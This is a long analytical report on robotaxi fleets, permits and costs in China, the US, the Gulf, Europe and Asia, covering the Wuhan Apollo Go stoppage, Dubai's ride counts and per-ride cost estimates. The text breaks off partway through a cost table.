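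WeRide's accounts suggest that many of its Chinese cars earn little or nothing. The company reports an average of 21 rides per car per day in China between July and September. If it had 1,500 cars there, a number between its July and October totals, they would have given about 2.9 million rides in the quarter. Yet WeRide's robotaxi revenue only just passed 100 million yuan, and more than 90% of it came from abroad, as 刘 (2026) also notes in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？*. That leaves around 10 million yuan for China, or between 3 and 4 yuan (about 50 US cents) a ride.

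Discounts may explain part of this, and WeRide's partners may keep part of the fares. A simpler explanation is that far fewer than 1,500 cars were in daily service and the average covers only those. In that case, the company's fleet total would overstate how many robotaxis passengers in China could book.

Apollo Go was probably the largest Chinese operator at the end of 2025, but its fleet has become harder to estimate. For the third quarter of 2026, Baidu reported the distance driven autonomously, about 34 million km, instead of the number of rides (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). That is about 370,000 km a day. Baidu's ride numbers implied a fleet of 1,500 to 2,500 cars in late 2025, and a fleet of that size would cover this distance if each car drove between 150 and 250 km a day, which is normal for a taxi. The distance is therefore compatible with no growth in the number of working cars, though the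 whole fleet could be larger if many cars stood idle.

Baidu reported that driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in one quarter. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, points out that Baidu did not give the number of cars or the rides per car there, so outsiders cannot tell whether each car became busier or Baidu added cars. Baidu may also have moved some cars from Wuhan, where it had little use for them by then. The same analysis notes that some of Apollo Go's 30 cities are still at the testing stage.

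Ruqi Mobility, a ride-hailing platform in southern China, had more than 600 robotaxis in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hengqin by November 2026, twice as many as at the end of 2025, according to *如祺出行自动驾驶商业化提速 Robotaxi运营规模翻倍* (周, 2026). The figures above may already include some of these cars.

### How Chinese cities license robotaxis

China's ministries set the general rules, but a robotaxi company deals mainly with city governments. A city opens a pilot zone, often an industrial district with wide new roads, and lists the streets where self-driving cars may go. The company then needs approval for each stage of its launch, ending with the removal of the safety operator from the car. The company usually has to repeat much of this process in the next city.

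Under guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023, a taxi may operate without a safety operator on board only in a designated area and with the city government's consent. The company must also have at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars in early 2026. The jobs aren't identical, but a company that follows the Chinese rule needs many more remote staff per car.

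City officials decide whether a robotaxi may run driverless, which roads it may use, whether it may charge fares and how many cars the company may add. These decisions determine how much a robotaxi can earn. 虎嗅网 gives this as one reason success in one city doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

Four cities moved early, each for reasons of its own:

- **Wuhan** is a carmaking city, and its economic development zone is home to the state-owned manufacturer Dongfeng. It licensed driverless paid rides in August 2022 and then kept enlarging the area, to 3,000 km² in the end.
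- **Beijing** set up a demonstration zone in 2020 in Yizhuang, an industrial suburb in the south-east. Baidu has its headquarters in the city, and Pony.ai has long had a base there.
- **Guangzhou** is WeRide's home and Pony.ai's other base. It is also home to GAC, which builds cars for robotaxi services.
- **Shenzhen** can pass its own economic laws as a special economic zone. Its regulation of August 2022 was the first in China to give cars without a driver a legal place on city roads and to settle who is liable when one crashes.

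Nearly all of these cases involve local companies and local industrial policy. Officials who licensed robotaxis in Guangzhou were also helping Guangzhou employers, so it is hard to tell whether favorable rules attracted the companies or came about because of them.

### The Wuhan stoppage and the permit freeze

Wuhan was Apollo Go's largest driverless zone until the evening of 31 March 2026, when many of its cars stopped in the road and could not be moved. 김 (2026) reports dozens of stopped cars, some on elevated roads, in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, while San Vicente (2026) reports about a hundred in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Some passengers sat inside for a long time, emergency call buttons failed in some cars, and there were reports of rear-end collisions. The police found no injuries and blamed a system fault.

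FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes one passenger's account of a breakdown. The car turned a corner and stopped suddenly, and its screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an employee, who blamed a network fault. The passenger then got out and walked away.

The next day, Apollo Go stopped taking bookings across Wuhan. By early September, Baidu had still not published the cause. Someone in the industry told the Chinese news site The Paper that the cars had probably run into an unexpected problem and stopped as a precaution, as Waymo's had when a power cut switched off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. That may be right, but a precaution that is sensible for one car on a quiet street is dangerous when dozens of cars take it at once on main roads.

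Regulators told the whole industry, not only Baidu, to inspect itself, and several companies slowed their expansion, according to a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin that 虎嗅网 cites. China also froze new robotaxi permits for several months. It began issuing them again in July, when the driving-software company Momenta received a licence to test in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*).

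The freeze did not shut down services that already had permits, and some new permits seem to have been issued despite it. Pony.ai says it received a licence for more of central Guangzhou in April 2026, after the stoppage. The freeze did not slow production either. Pony.ai's fleet almost doubled between late March and the end of September, but the total probably includes cars still waiting for permits. Fleet growth in China is therefore a less reliable sign of growth in service for 2026 than for 2025.

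In August, China's central government approved a mandatory national standard for automated driving (潘, 2026, *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？*). The standard could reduce the differences between cities' requirements, but each city will still decide on streets, fares and numbers of cars.

Apollo Go's service in Wuhan has recovered slowly. In early August, residents posted that they could book its cars again in outlying districts. Passengers in the economic development zone completed rides, but in Caidian the app accepted bookings and then found no car. The city centre remained closed. In November, local officials told a resident that Apollo Go was doing road tests in the economic development zone before bringing back commercial service in stages. The August rides may have been part of those tests, or the officials may have meant a later, larger relaunch. Either way, service was not back to normal eight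 months after the stoppage in the city where Baidu had gone furthest, and Baidu did not mention Wuhan in its account of its third-quarter robotaxi progress.

### Why these two countries?

The best-supported explanations for the concentration are money, long testing and a workable route to a permit. The supply of vehicles and the size of ride-hailing markets explain less of it, and US limits on Chinese software do not explain it.

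Robotaxi companies spend money for years before they earn it back. Waymo raised $5 billion of debt in October 2026 alone, according to DiMauro. In the third quarter, Pony.ai spent 403 million yuan on research and development against revenue of 299 million, and WeRide spent 465 million against 322 million, according to 刘. Cruise's robotaxi business ended when General Motors stopped paying for it. Motional nearly shut down in 2024 but survived with Hyundai's backing.

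Funding explains which robotaxi companies survived better than it explains where they operate. Korea's Hyundai pays for robotaxis in Las Vegas, and Japan's Toyota builds them with Pony.ai in China. Yet neither Seoul nor Tokyo had a large fleet by 2025, and the IEA found only testing in Korea and Japan.

Testing helps with the second question, because driving experience is partly local. Waymo began in 2009 and gave its first paid ride nine years later. Motional's predecessor was already carrying Lyft passengers in Las Vegas in 2018 with safety operators on board, and removing them took another eight years and a change of owner. Making a system that can be trusted without a safety operator takes years, much longer than meeting the legal minimum for testing. A company with 20 cars that each cover 100 miles a day could complete the 50,000 miles California requires with a safety operator in 25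 days.

Once a company has done that, it can expand to new cities quickly. Waymo, for example, went from 13 metropolitan areas to 15 in seven weeks. A few American and Chinese companies started early, which gave them a lead in the number of cars, and they expanded in their home countries first. But this doesn't explain why the testing a decade earlier happened where it did.

Robotaxi growth depends partly on government permission, but lax rules don't explain it. Arizona's light rules attracted Waymo's first paid service, yet Waymo now has only about 500 cars in Phoenix and more than 2,000 in California, which has the most demanding rules of any state where it operates. California gives companies something else they need, a published list of steps that ends in a permit to charge for driverless rides. Chinese pilot cities offer a similar sequence, though officials have more discretion over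 each step.

The events of 2026 are the best test of how much permission matters, because the rules changed while the companies, cars and customers stayed the same. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence because countries differ in many other ways. Apollo Go lost its largest market overnight and had not recovered it by November. Waymo lost its freeway trips in five cities after one agency in one state objected. In both cases the authorities acted after dangerous failures, so the technology was part of the cause, but cars that had been carrying passengers one day could not carry them, or could not use the same roads, the next day.

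Vehicle supply affects the size of a fleet more than it affects where the fleet starts. Pony.ai could hardly have more than doubled its fleet in nine months without three carmakers ready to build for it. But Germany, Japan and Korea also make millions of cars and have no comparable fleets. Waymo doesn't depend on American factories. The vans it is now adding come from Zeekr, a Chinese brand, as Stumpf mentions, and Waymo fits its own computers and sensors.

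The size of a country's ride-hailing market explains the national pattern even less well. India, Brazil and Indonesia also have enormous ride-hailing markets, but the IEA placed no commercial robotaxi services there. Waymo was also able to grow without a ride-hailing platform's customers. It built its largest fleets around its own app, and Bloomberg's estimates list only Austin and Atlanta, with about 500 cars between them, as cities it serves through Uber. Demand clearly does matter when a company chooses a city, since San Francisco's 1,200 cars would have few passengers in a small town.

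The U.S. Commerce Department adopted its limits on Chinese vehicle software in January 2025, when both countries already had driverless services, so the limits did not cause the concentration. They ban the sale of cars with Chinese-linked driving or communication software from the 2027 model year, and cars with Chinese-linked communication hardware three years later. Waymo can still buy a Chinese-built van if it replaces the systems the rule covers, but Pony.ai and WeRide could not use their own driving systems in the United States. Foreign companies also face obstacles in China, including tight restrictions on who may map its roads.

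These barriers explain why the two countries have separate sets of operators. If anything, they should weaken the concentration over time, because a Chinese company that can't enter the United States has to look for growth elsewhere. WeRide already earns more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue outside China, with about a quarter of its cars.

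## Why did Dubai and Abu Dhabi start before most of Europe?

Dubai and Abu Dhabi started early mainly because each has a single transport authority that could approve the whole service. Both authorities wanted robotaxis and let in Chinese companies whose cars already drove themselves elsewhere. In most of Europe, a company needs separate approvals for the vehicle, running it without a driver, and carrying passengers.

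WeRide and Uber began selling driverless rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. A year later, no company appears to have been selling them in any European city, although people in Zagreb could pay for a ride with a safety operator on board. Dubai's robotaxis gave only about 50 rides a day in August 2026, so the Gulf's lead is still small in that respect.

### Abu Dhabi: four years from first passengers to driverless rides

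The Gulf services divide the work in much the same way. A public authority grants the permits, a Chinese company supplies the driving system, a local company runs the cars, and passengers book through an app.

| | WeRide in Abu Dhabi | Apollo Go in Abu Dhabi | Apollo Go in Dubai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator** | Integrated Transport Centre | Integrated Transport Centre | Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) |
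| **Driverless permit** | October 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026, for testing |
| **Local fleet operator** | Tawasul | AutoGo | New Horizon Luxury Transport, for the cars on Uber |
| **Booking** | Uber | AutoGo's app | Apollo Go's app, and Uber since August 2026 |
| **Start of driverless commercial service** | November 2025 | Early 2026 | March 2026 |
| **Latest fleet** | Part of about 600 WeRide cars in the Middle East (October 2026) | Not published | Part of Dubai's total of 144 (August 2026) |

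WeRide's cars first carried passengers in Abu Dhabi in late 2021, on Yas Island, a leisure district with theme parks and a Formula 1 track. The rides were free and had safety operators. The United Arab Emirates gave WeRide a national licence for self-driving vehicles in July 2023, and Uber added the cars to its app in December 2024, still with an employee on board. WeRide received a permit to sell driverless rides in October 2025, and its *Global Expansion Accelerates* (2025) lists Yas Island as the starting point for those rides also.

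That is not especially fast, since Waymo needed less than two years to get from its first paid rides in the Phoenix suburbs to driverless rides for the general public there. But the Abu Dhabi fleet grew unusually quickly afterwards. WeRide had about 150 robotaxis in the whole Middle East in November 2025 and four times as many a year later. The company can add cars without buying them. Its local partners pay for the cars and run them day to day, while WeRide concentrates on the driving system and remote support, according to its third-quarter results.

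WeRide expected to have more than 300 cars in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2026, according to Quartr's *WeRide (WRD) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. The company doesn't publish a separate count for the city, but it had about 400 cars in the Middle East at the end of July. Dubai had 144 robotaxis from all suppliers in August, so at least about 250 of WeRide's cars must have been elsewhere, most of them probably in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. WeRide has since added 200 cars in the region. The Abu Dhabi target therefore looks within reach, though it is unclear how many of the cars run driverless. The company also plans to have tens of thousands of robotaxis in the Middle East by 2030, which would require a fleet more than 30 times its present size.

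Apollo Go came to Abu Dhabi in 2025 through AutoGo, a local company that runs the cars and has its own booking app. AutoGo belongs to K2, an AI company owned by the Abu Dhabi government. 财经网's *曹操出行与K2集团达成合作，计划年内于阿布扎比投放首批Robotaxi车辆* (2026) reports that K2 is also partnering with another Chinese company, the ride-hailing firm CaoCao, which will supply vehicles, technical support and training while K2 provides test sites and operating facilities. The two planned to start testing in Abu Dhabi and put their first robotaxis there in 2026.

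So the same government licenses robotaxis and owns a company that runs them. This helps explain why permits come quickly. It also gives the government a commercial interest in the services its regulator judges.

### Dubai: 144 cars and 50 rides a day

Dubai first chose an American supplier, Cruise, which signed an agreement with the RTA in 2021 and planned to have up to 4,000 cars in the city by 2030. That plan ended when Cruise's robotaxi business shut down. In 2023 Dubai passed a law that put the RTA in charge of licensing self-driving vehicles. The law also requires operators to compensate anyone their cars harm, but lets operators recover the money from whoever was at fault.

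The RTA then turned to Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai. Under its 2025 agreement with the RTA, Baidu planned to deploy 100 Apollo Go cars by the end of that year and at least 1,000 by 2028. WeRide told investors that it had received a trial permit from the RTA in September 2025 and planned to offer supervised rides on Uber that year and driverless ones in 2026.

Apollo Go began commercial service in Dubai in March 2026, according to *Letter from Mideast* (Xia, 2026), an article for China's state news agency. By July a passenger could take a driverless trip for 5 dirhams, or about $1.36 (Hashmi, *How to try Dubai's new driverless taxi for Dh5*). The service was commercial in that passengers paid, but such low fares can't have covered much of the cost.

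In August, Uber added driverless Apollo Go cars to its app in Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim, two coastal districts. According to Gokulan in *No driver, no problem?*, passengers who order an UberX or Comfort ride there may get one.

The city's own figures from the same week show that the cars were carrying few passengers. By 19 August, Dubai's robotaxis had driven more than 4 million km and completed 7,613 passenger trips, according to TAG 91.1's *Dubai advances autonomous mobility as robotaxi travel tops 4 million km*. Of the 144 cars in the fleet, 48 were in active operation, "completing around 50 trips each day".

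That phrase must mean 50 trips a day for the whole fleet, because at 50 trips each, 48 cars would have reached the total of 7,613 in just over three days. At 50 trips a day, the fleet would have taken 152 days, which dates the start to about 20 March, the month when Apollo Go began commercial service. Each active car was therefore giving about one ride a day, compared with the 21 that WeRide reports in China.

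Nearly all of the four million kilometres must have come from testing, mapping and other driving without passengers. The total is more than 500 km for every completed trip, and few journeys within Dubai are longer than 50 km.

Dubai has passed its first target for robotaxi numbers, but few people ride in them. Its 144 cars exceed the 100 planned for the end of 2025, though they arrived later and came from several suppliers instead of Baidu alone. Reaching the target of 1,000 by 2028 would take a fleet about seven times as large. The government also wants a quarter of all trips in Dubai to be autonomous by 2030. The driverless metro, which opened in 2009, counts towards that goal and will have to supply most of it. Robotaxis carried about one in 38,000 of the 1.9 million people who rode public transport, taxis and shared vehicles each day in the first half of 2026.

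Uber's launch should have raised the number of rides, because it offered the cars to people who were already looking for a taxi. WeRide reports that it now covers the main parts of central Dubai and aims to cover the whole centre by the end of the year. In November, Uber committed $50 million to bring driverless rides to Jumeirah, Downtown Dubai and the financial district by 2027, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026). Dubai has not published a newer trip count that would show whether the number of rides rose.

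### Why permission came quickly in the Gulf

Chen Qiang, who runs Baidu's self-driving business in the UAE, told Xia that modern infrastructure, efficient regulation and strong demand let companies move quickly from testing to commercial service. Chen depends on the goodwill of the UAE authorities, so this praise is not independent evidence. But evidence from other cities in the region supports the claim about regulation.

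In Doha, Pony.ai and Qatar's national transport company, Mowasalat, began testing on public roads in August 2025. Monika (2026) reports in *Pony.ai, Mowasalat launch fully driverless Robotaxi rides in Doha* that they began paid commercial service within four months. The first rides without a safety operator came only in September 2026, at a forum hosted by the transport ministry. In Riyadh, WeRide's cars joined the Uber app in October 2025.

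Demand explains much less. Fifty rides a day is not evidence of strong demand for robotaxis in Dubai before they launched. Taxi drivers also earn far less in the Gulf than in Western Europe, so replacing them saves less money, and wages don't explain why Dubai started before Zurich.

The technology isn't very different either. WeRide supplies the cars for Abu Dhabi, Madrid and Zurich, and Pony.ai supplies those for Doha and Zagreb. These companies, using similar cars, got permission to sell driverless rides in the Gulf but not yet in Europe. The comparison isn't perfect, because wide, dry roads with few cyclists are easier for the software than the centre of an old European city. A European regulator might reasonably want more testing for that reason alone. Still, permission is the most obvious remaining difference between places with the same supplier.

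### What has started in Europe

In May 2026, the IEA described robotaxis in Europe as at the testing stage. That was correct, and still appears to be, under its definition of a commercial service, which must not need a safety operator. But Europe already had more than closed tests by then, and a few things have started since.

| City | Tests | Public rides with a safety operator | Driverless paid rides |
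|---|---|---|---|
| **Zagreb** | Before April 2026 | Paid rides since April 2026 (Verne, with Pony.ai) | None reported |
| **Zurich** | Since 2025, in the canton (WeRide) | 2026, in the canton; probably with safety operators | Planned for 2026, not reported |
| **Luxembourg** | Permit since April 2025 (Pony.ai) | None reported | None reported |
| **Oslo** | Volkswagen vans planned for 2026, after earlier trials | None reported | None reported |
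| **Hamburg** | Under way with Volkswagen vans (MOIA) | Selected passengers only | None reported |
| **Munich** | Planned for 2026 (Uber and Momenta) | None reported | None reported |
| **Madrid** | Licence since September 2026 (WeRide and Uber) | Service planned by the end of 2026 | None reported |
| **London** | Since late 2025 (Waymo) | None reported | Planned by Waymo, not reported |

Zagreb's service is the most advanced. Verne, a Croatian company founded by the sports-car maker Mate Rimac, planned to use its own two-seat vehicle with no steering wheel. It launched instead with ordinary electric cars that use Pony.ai's driving system and have an employee on board. Passengers pay for rides in cars that drive themselves, much as Waymo's first customers did in 2018. At the end of September 2026, however, all of Pony.ai's driverless paid services were in China.

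Zurich is easy to misunderstand because it has two projects. WeRide already runs robotaxis with Swiss Federal Railways in an area of small towns in the canton, outside the city, and 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) lists the canton among the company's robotaxi locations. In its results, WeRide appears to credit the Swiss project with more than 20,000 Level 4 rides by the end of September, though this total may include self-driving bus rides.

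The other project is the commercial service that WeRide and Uber announced for Zurich in June. It would make Zurich the first Swiss region with on-demand self-driving taxis, according to Swissinfo's *Uber and WeRide to bring self-driving taxis to Zurich* (2026). Gasgoo's *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis* (2026) reports that the Federal Roads Office supports the plan and that the launch was due later in the year, after regulatory clearance.

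WeRide had expected to offer driverless rides to the public in Zurich in the first half of 2026, but seems to have missed that date. In its November results, WeRide said that one of its buses at Zurich Airport now runs with no safety operator on board, and presented this as one of the first such services in Europe. It would very likely have mentioned driverless taxis nearby too, so the robotaxis in the canton probably still had staff on board.

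Madrid's timetable looks even tighter. On 2 June, WeRide and Uber announced a pilot there, their first joint project in Europe, according to Gasgoo's *WeRide Partners with Uber to Enter Spain* (2026). AVOMO will run the fleet. In September, Spain's traffic authority granted what WeRide calls the country's first operating licence for a Level 4 passenger car. *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026) reported in October that the partners still planned to launch by the end of the year.

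The word "operating" is misleading here. The licence lets the companies test cars on public roads, and WeRide described it as the start of mapping in the Madrid area, which is only the first stage of a launch. Three or four months would be enough for a small service with employees in the cars, but a driverless one by New Year is very unlikely.

Waymo has been testing in London since late 2025 with trained staff at the wheel. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, also has plans there with Uber. Neither company appears to have opened a paid driverless service in London, and in October 2026 Waymo carried passengers only in American metropolitan areas.

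Bolt also plans a European fleet with the American carmaker Lucid, and Pony.ai plans one with Uber. Walford (2026) noted in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in August that WeRide has signed an agreement with the Danish car-sharing company GreenMobility. Companies often intend to introduce these cars over several years, and a fleet count should not include any car before it arrives.

*Three robotaxi start dates for Madrid, and why 2027 is crowded*, a review of 30 reports on self-driving vehicles by the business directory TrustList, found that companies had set most passenger launches for 2027 and that three operators had named start dates for Madrid alone. These dates are the companies' own promises, and WeRide's experience in Zurich suggests treating them as the earliest possible ones.

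### The approvals a European service needs

A robotaxi company in the European Union first needs approval for its vehicle. Carmakers normally get this through type approval, in which a national authority checks one design and the maker can then sell identical cars throughout the EU. Since August 2022, EU rules have allowed type approval for cars with no human driver if they operate within a defined area or on set routes. The maker must describe the conditions in which the system can drive, show how it handles foreseeable failures and dangerous situations, and submit to audits and tests. It must also report serious incidents after the cars enter service.

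These rules cover only what EU law calls small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU. No robotaxi company has come near that limit in Europe, so it isn't why Madrid has no driverless service. WeRide's entire Middle Eastern fleet is less than half of one year's allowance. The limit does affect how much companies are willing to invest, because a factory line for a purpose-built robotaxi pays off only at much higher volumes. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted to allow larger numbers.

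Even with type approval, a company can run the cars only where national traffic law allows it. For decades, traffic law was based on the assumption that every car has a driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the 1968 treaty behind most European traffic codes, required one. An amendment in force since July 2022 lets an automated system satisfy that requirement if national law permits it.

Countries have used this freedom differently. Germany legalised Level 4 driving in 2021. An operator there needs a vehicle permit, a licence to carry passengers, approval of its service area from the authority responsible under state law, and a "technical supervisor", a person outside the car who can switch the system off or authorise a manoeuvre. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has allowed driverless vehicles on officially approved routes since March 2025. Spain and Norway have relied on testing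 programmes. A company that has met one country's rules must therefore meet different rules in the next, even with an identical car.

In June 2026, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration to coordinate tests of self-driving vehicles across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). This could eventually spare companies some repeated testing. But the declaration is a political promise and does not change any country's traffic laws, so companies still need the same permits as before.

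Britain chose to write one comprehensive law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. If no one in the car could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

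Companies can charge for driverless rides before the rest of the Act takes effect. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026, using a separate part of the Act that creates permits for automated passenger services. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. In London that is Transport for London, which can stop a service, as can the Transport Secretary. Permit holders must publish reports on how they serve disabled and older passengers.

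### Is Europe too slow?

Germany legalised driverless cars two years before Dubai passed its own law and has some of the world's largest carmakers, but it still has no driverless robotaxi service. A missing law can hardly explain this. The delay comes partly from the several approvals needed after legalisation and partly from industry, since Volkswagen's self-driving van was not ready for driverless service when the law took effect. Croatia has no comparable car industry, but it got a paid service running before Germany by bringing in a foreign driving system.

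Some of the approvals also add little safety. Once Spanish officials have examined how WeRide's car detects a pedestrian or stops after a sensor fails, Swiss or Danish officials learn little from asking for the same proof. They still need to know how the car handles trams, snow or local junctions. In the June declaration, 17 governments admitted that their tests could be better coordinated.

Delay is harmful if robotaxis turn out to be safer than human drivers. A few hundred robotaxis would have prevented very few of the almost 20,000 deaths on EU roads in 2024, however well they drove. The serious harm would come later, if a slow start kept Europe from having large fleets in the 2030s. Companies might also develop their cars around other regions' streets and leave European cities until last.

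European regulators have little evidence from the Gulf to rely on. Dubai's announcement in August gave the distance driven, the number of trips and a 97% satisfaction rate, but not the number of crashes. Passengers can judge whether a ride was smooth, but not whether the car would have stopped for a child. And 7,613 trips are far too few to measure how often rare, serious accidents happen. WeRide has driven more in Abu Dhabi, but a European regulator would need its crash and intervention records to judge its safety.

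The stoppage of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan came in the same month that the company began commercial service in Dubai. Baidu had still not published the cause when Uber added the cars to its app in Dubai. The RTA may have received an explanation in private, but the public could not check whether the fault might recur. A European authority would have been right to wait for Baidu to publish the cause.

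European regulators therefore have good reason to keep safety operators in the cars until a company has shown on local streets that it can do without them. They have much less reason to make each company prove the same things about the same car again in each country. Europe could remove most of that repetition without lowering the standard for driverless service. It has probably lost little by waiting so far, because few people ride in Dubai's robotaxis, but that would change if the Gulf fleets became both large and busy.

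### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Early laws and a strong car industry weren't enough for an early start in Japan and South Korea either. Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023, with permits from the police authorities in each prefecture, but the first approvals went to slow shuttles on fixed routes. Waymo began driving in Tokyo in 2025 with a local taxi company, at first with people at the wheel to collect data. In South Korea, robotaxis with safety operators have carried passengers at night in Seoul's Gangnam district since 2024, and the government has chosen the city of Gwangju for a trial with 200 cars. Singapore resembles the Gulf more closely because a single agency, the Land Transport Authority, plans the routes, selects the companies and licenses the vehicles. It started with Punggol, a newer residential district where the ride-hailing platform Grab uses WeRide's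 cars and the taxi company ComfortDelGro uses Pony.ai's. A single authority can make decisions faster, but Singapore's chose to go slowly, keeping safety operators on board at the start and setting a modest target of 100 to 150 self-driving vehicles by the end of 2026.

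## What does a robotaxi ride cost to provide?

A ride in a busy American robotaxi probably costs about $7 to provide, and a ride in one that gives half as many costs about $15. These figures cover the car, its electricity and insurance, and the people who look after it, but not the costs of developing software and expanding to new cities, which keep the companies far from profit. No operator publishes a full cost per ride, so these estimates combine vehicle prices, staffing ratios and ride counts from different sources.

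### What a company pays for instead of a driver

The driver accounts for over half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to the IEA. Removing the driver from a ride that costs $20 to provide therefore saves more than $10, and a robotaxi is cheaper only if whatever replaces the driver costs less than the amount saved.

A robotaxi service still needs a lot of human work, because drivers do more than drive. They also clean and refuel the car, notice soft tyres and find phones left on the back seat. Many ride-hailing drivers also own their cars, so the platform pays nothing while those cars are idle, whereas a robotaxi company has to pay for its cars at every hour of the day.

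| Cost | Taxi with a driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving** | Driver's pay, over half of the total | None, if the car is driverless |
| **Vehicle** | Ordinary car, often the driver's own | Electric car owned by the operator or a partner |
| **Sensors and computer** | None | A large extra cost for every car |
| **Depot** | Little or none, since many drivers park at home | Parking, chargers and ground staff near the service area |
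| **Cleaning** | Done by the driver | Paid staff |
| **Fuel or charging** | Often paid by the driver | Electricity, plus empty trips to the charger |
| **Insurance** | Commercial premium | Commercial premium, sometimes lower |
| **Remote assistance** | None | Staff on duty day and night |
| **Platform fee** | Commission to Uber, Lyft or a similar app | The same on those apps; otherwise the cost of running an app |

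Some operators hire contractors to run and maintain their vehicles. Waymo uses one called Moove for vehicle operations, charging and maintenance, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. Vehicle design can also reduce the cost of this work. Waymo's newest vehicle, a van called the Ojai, charges faster than its predecessor and is easier to clean and repair, according to Electrek.

Insurance is already cheaper for at least one company. Pony AI reported in November 2026 that the premium for each of its newest robotaxis had fallen by 19% on renewal. The premium is now about 40% of that for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. An insurer loses money if it sets a premium too low, so the premium is better evidence than a company's own forecast of its costs.

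### Why the cars became cheaper

The IEA puts the cost of Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace at more than $100,000, its newer models at around $70,000, and Baidu's RT6 at under $30,000. It attributes the fall mainly to companies fitting fewer sensors and to cheaper electric cars, batteries and sensors. The Jaguar had 40 sensors. The current Waymo system has 23 (13 cameras, four lidars and six radars), according to Waymo (2024).

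Chinese companies benefited most from cheaper lidar, because carmakers in China buy it in large numbers for driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. Pony.ai's newest driving system uses only parts built to carmakers' standards, and its components cost 70% less than the previous generation's, according to *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*.

Waymo wrote in 2024 that its new system came at a "significantly reduced cost", and Waymo (2026) describes a simpler configuration that "drives down costs", but neither post gives a price. newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) reports that the company puts the hardware at under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half the cost of the earlier system. Electrek calls the same number a target, so Waymo may not have reached it yet.

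Outside estimates for the whole vehicle are much higher than the IEA's. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, puts the Ojai at roughly $125,000 and the Jaguar at about $200,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. The same article gives about $38,000 for the Ojai's base vehicle, which the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds. With $20,000 of hardware, the total is $58,000. The IEA's $70,000 would leave a reasonable $12,000 for fitting and testing, while Morgan Stanley's estimate would leave $67,000. Import duty could explain part of that, since the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in 2024, which would add $38,000 to Waymo's cost for each van.

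The Jaguar's base vehicle cost about $75,000, and its driving hardware must have cost at least $40,000 if the new system costs less than half as much. The IEA's "more than $100,000" is therefore correct but close to the minimum total of about $115,000. For the newer Waymo vehicles, a range of $70,000 to $125,000 is safer than the IEA's single number.

The RT6 figure is harder to check because it comes from Baidu, which announced it in 2025. It covers manufacturing but not development. The figure seems possible but ambitious, given a competitor's plans. S&P Global's *Auto China 2026* (2026) reports that Pony.ai is aiming for less than 230,000 yuan (about $33,000) per car, including the battery and driving system, but not until 2027.

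### How many rides does each car give?

A company pays for a car whether or not anyone rides in it, so the cost of each ride depends heavily on how much the car is used. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides come to about 71,000 a day. That is 23 rides per car per day using the 3,067 cars in its recall notice, or 18 using the 4,000 cars it had in October 2026. Neither result is reliable, because the ride and car counts come from different months.

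| Weekly rides | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (June 2026) | 3,067 (November 2025) | 23 |
| 500,000 (June 2026) | 4,000 (October 2026) | 18 |
| 500,000 (June 2026) | 3,500 (June 2026) | 20 |
| 400,000 (February 2026) | 3,000 (February 2026) | 19 |

The first row's average is too high because cars that Waymo added after November provided some of the rides. The second row's average is too low because it includes cars that were not yet in the fleet when passengers took those rides. The February row is the best match because Waymo published both numbers in the same statement. Waymo rounded down both weekly ride totals ("over 400,000"), so the real averages were probably a little above 19 and 20.

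California data provide another check on rides per car. Hubbard puts Waymo's driverless rides there at about 51,000 a day in September 2026, and Herger reproduces Bloomberg estimates of at least 2,100 Waymo cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles combined. That is at most about 24 rides per car per day. Waymo's cars are probably busier in California than elsewhere, which is consistent with its newer cities having small fleets and fewer regular customers.

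Chinese operators report similar numbers. Pony.ai's cars in commercial service averaged about 15 orders a day in mid-2025, according to S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis*. Its newest cars in Shenzhen averaged 23 in February 2026, close to WeRide's 21. These averages may cover only working cars, whereas the Waymo calculations divide by the whole fleet.

### From yearly costs to a cost per ride

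The calculation itself is simple:

cost per ride = (yearly vehicle cost + yearly running cost) ÷ rides per year

At 20 rides a day, a car gives 7,300 rides a year. The costs are harder to establish. The website Live in the Future lists yearly amounts for each Waymo vehicle, but some of them look too low. For example, it assumes 120 miles of driving a day, while Waymo's February figures imply 190. The estimate below uses the website's figure for insurance, raises charging and maintenance for the longer distance, and triples the amount for cleaning and operations.

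| Yearly cost of one car | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $17,500 | $70,000 over four years, with no resale value |
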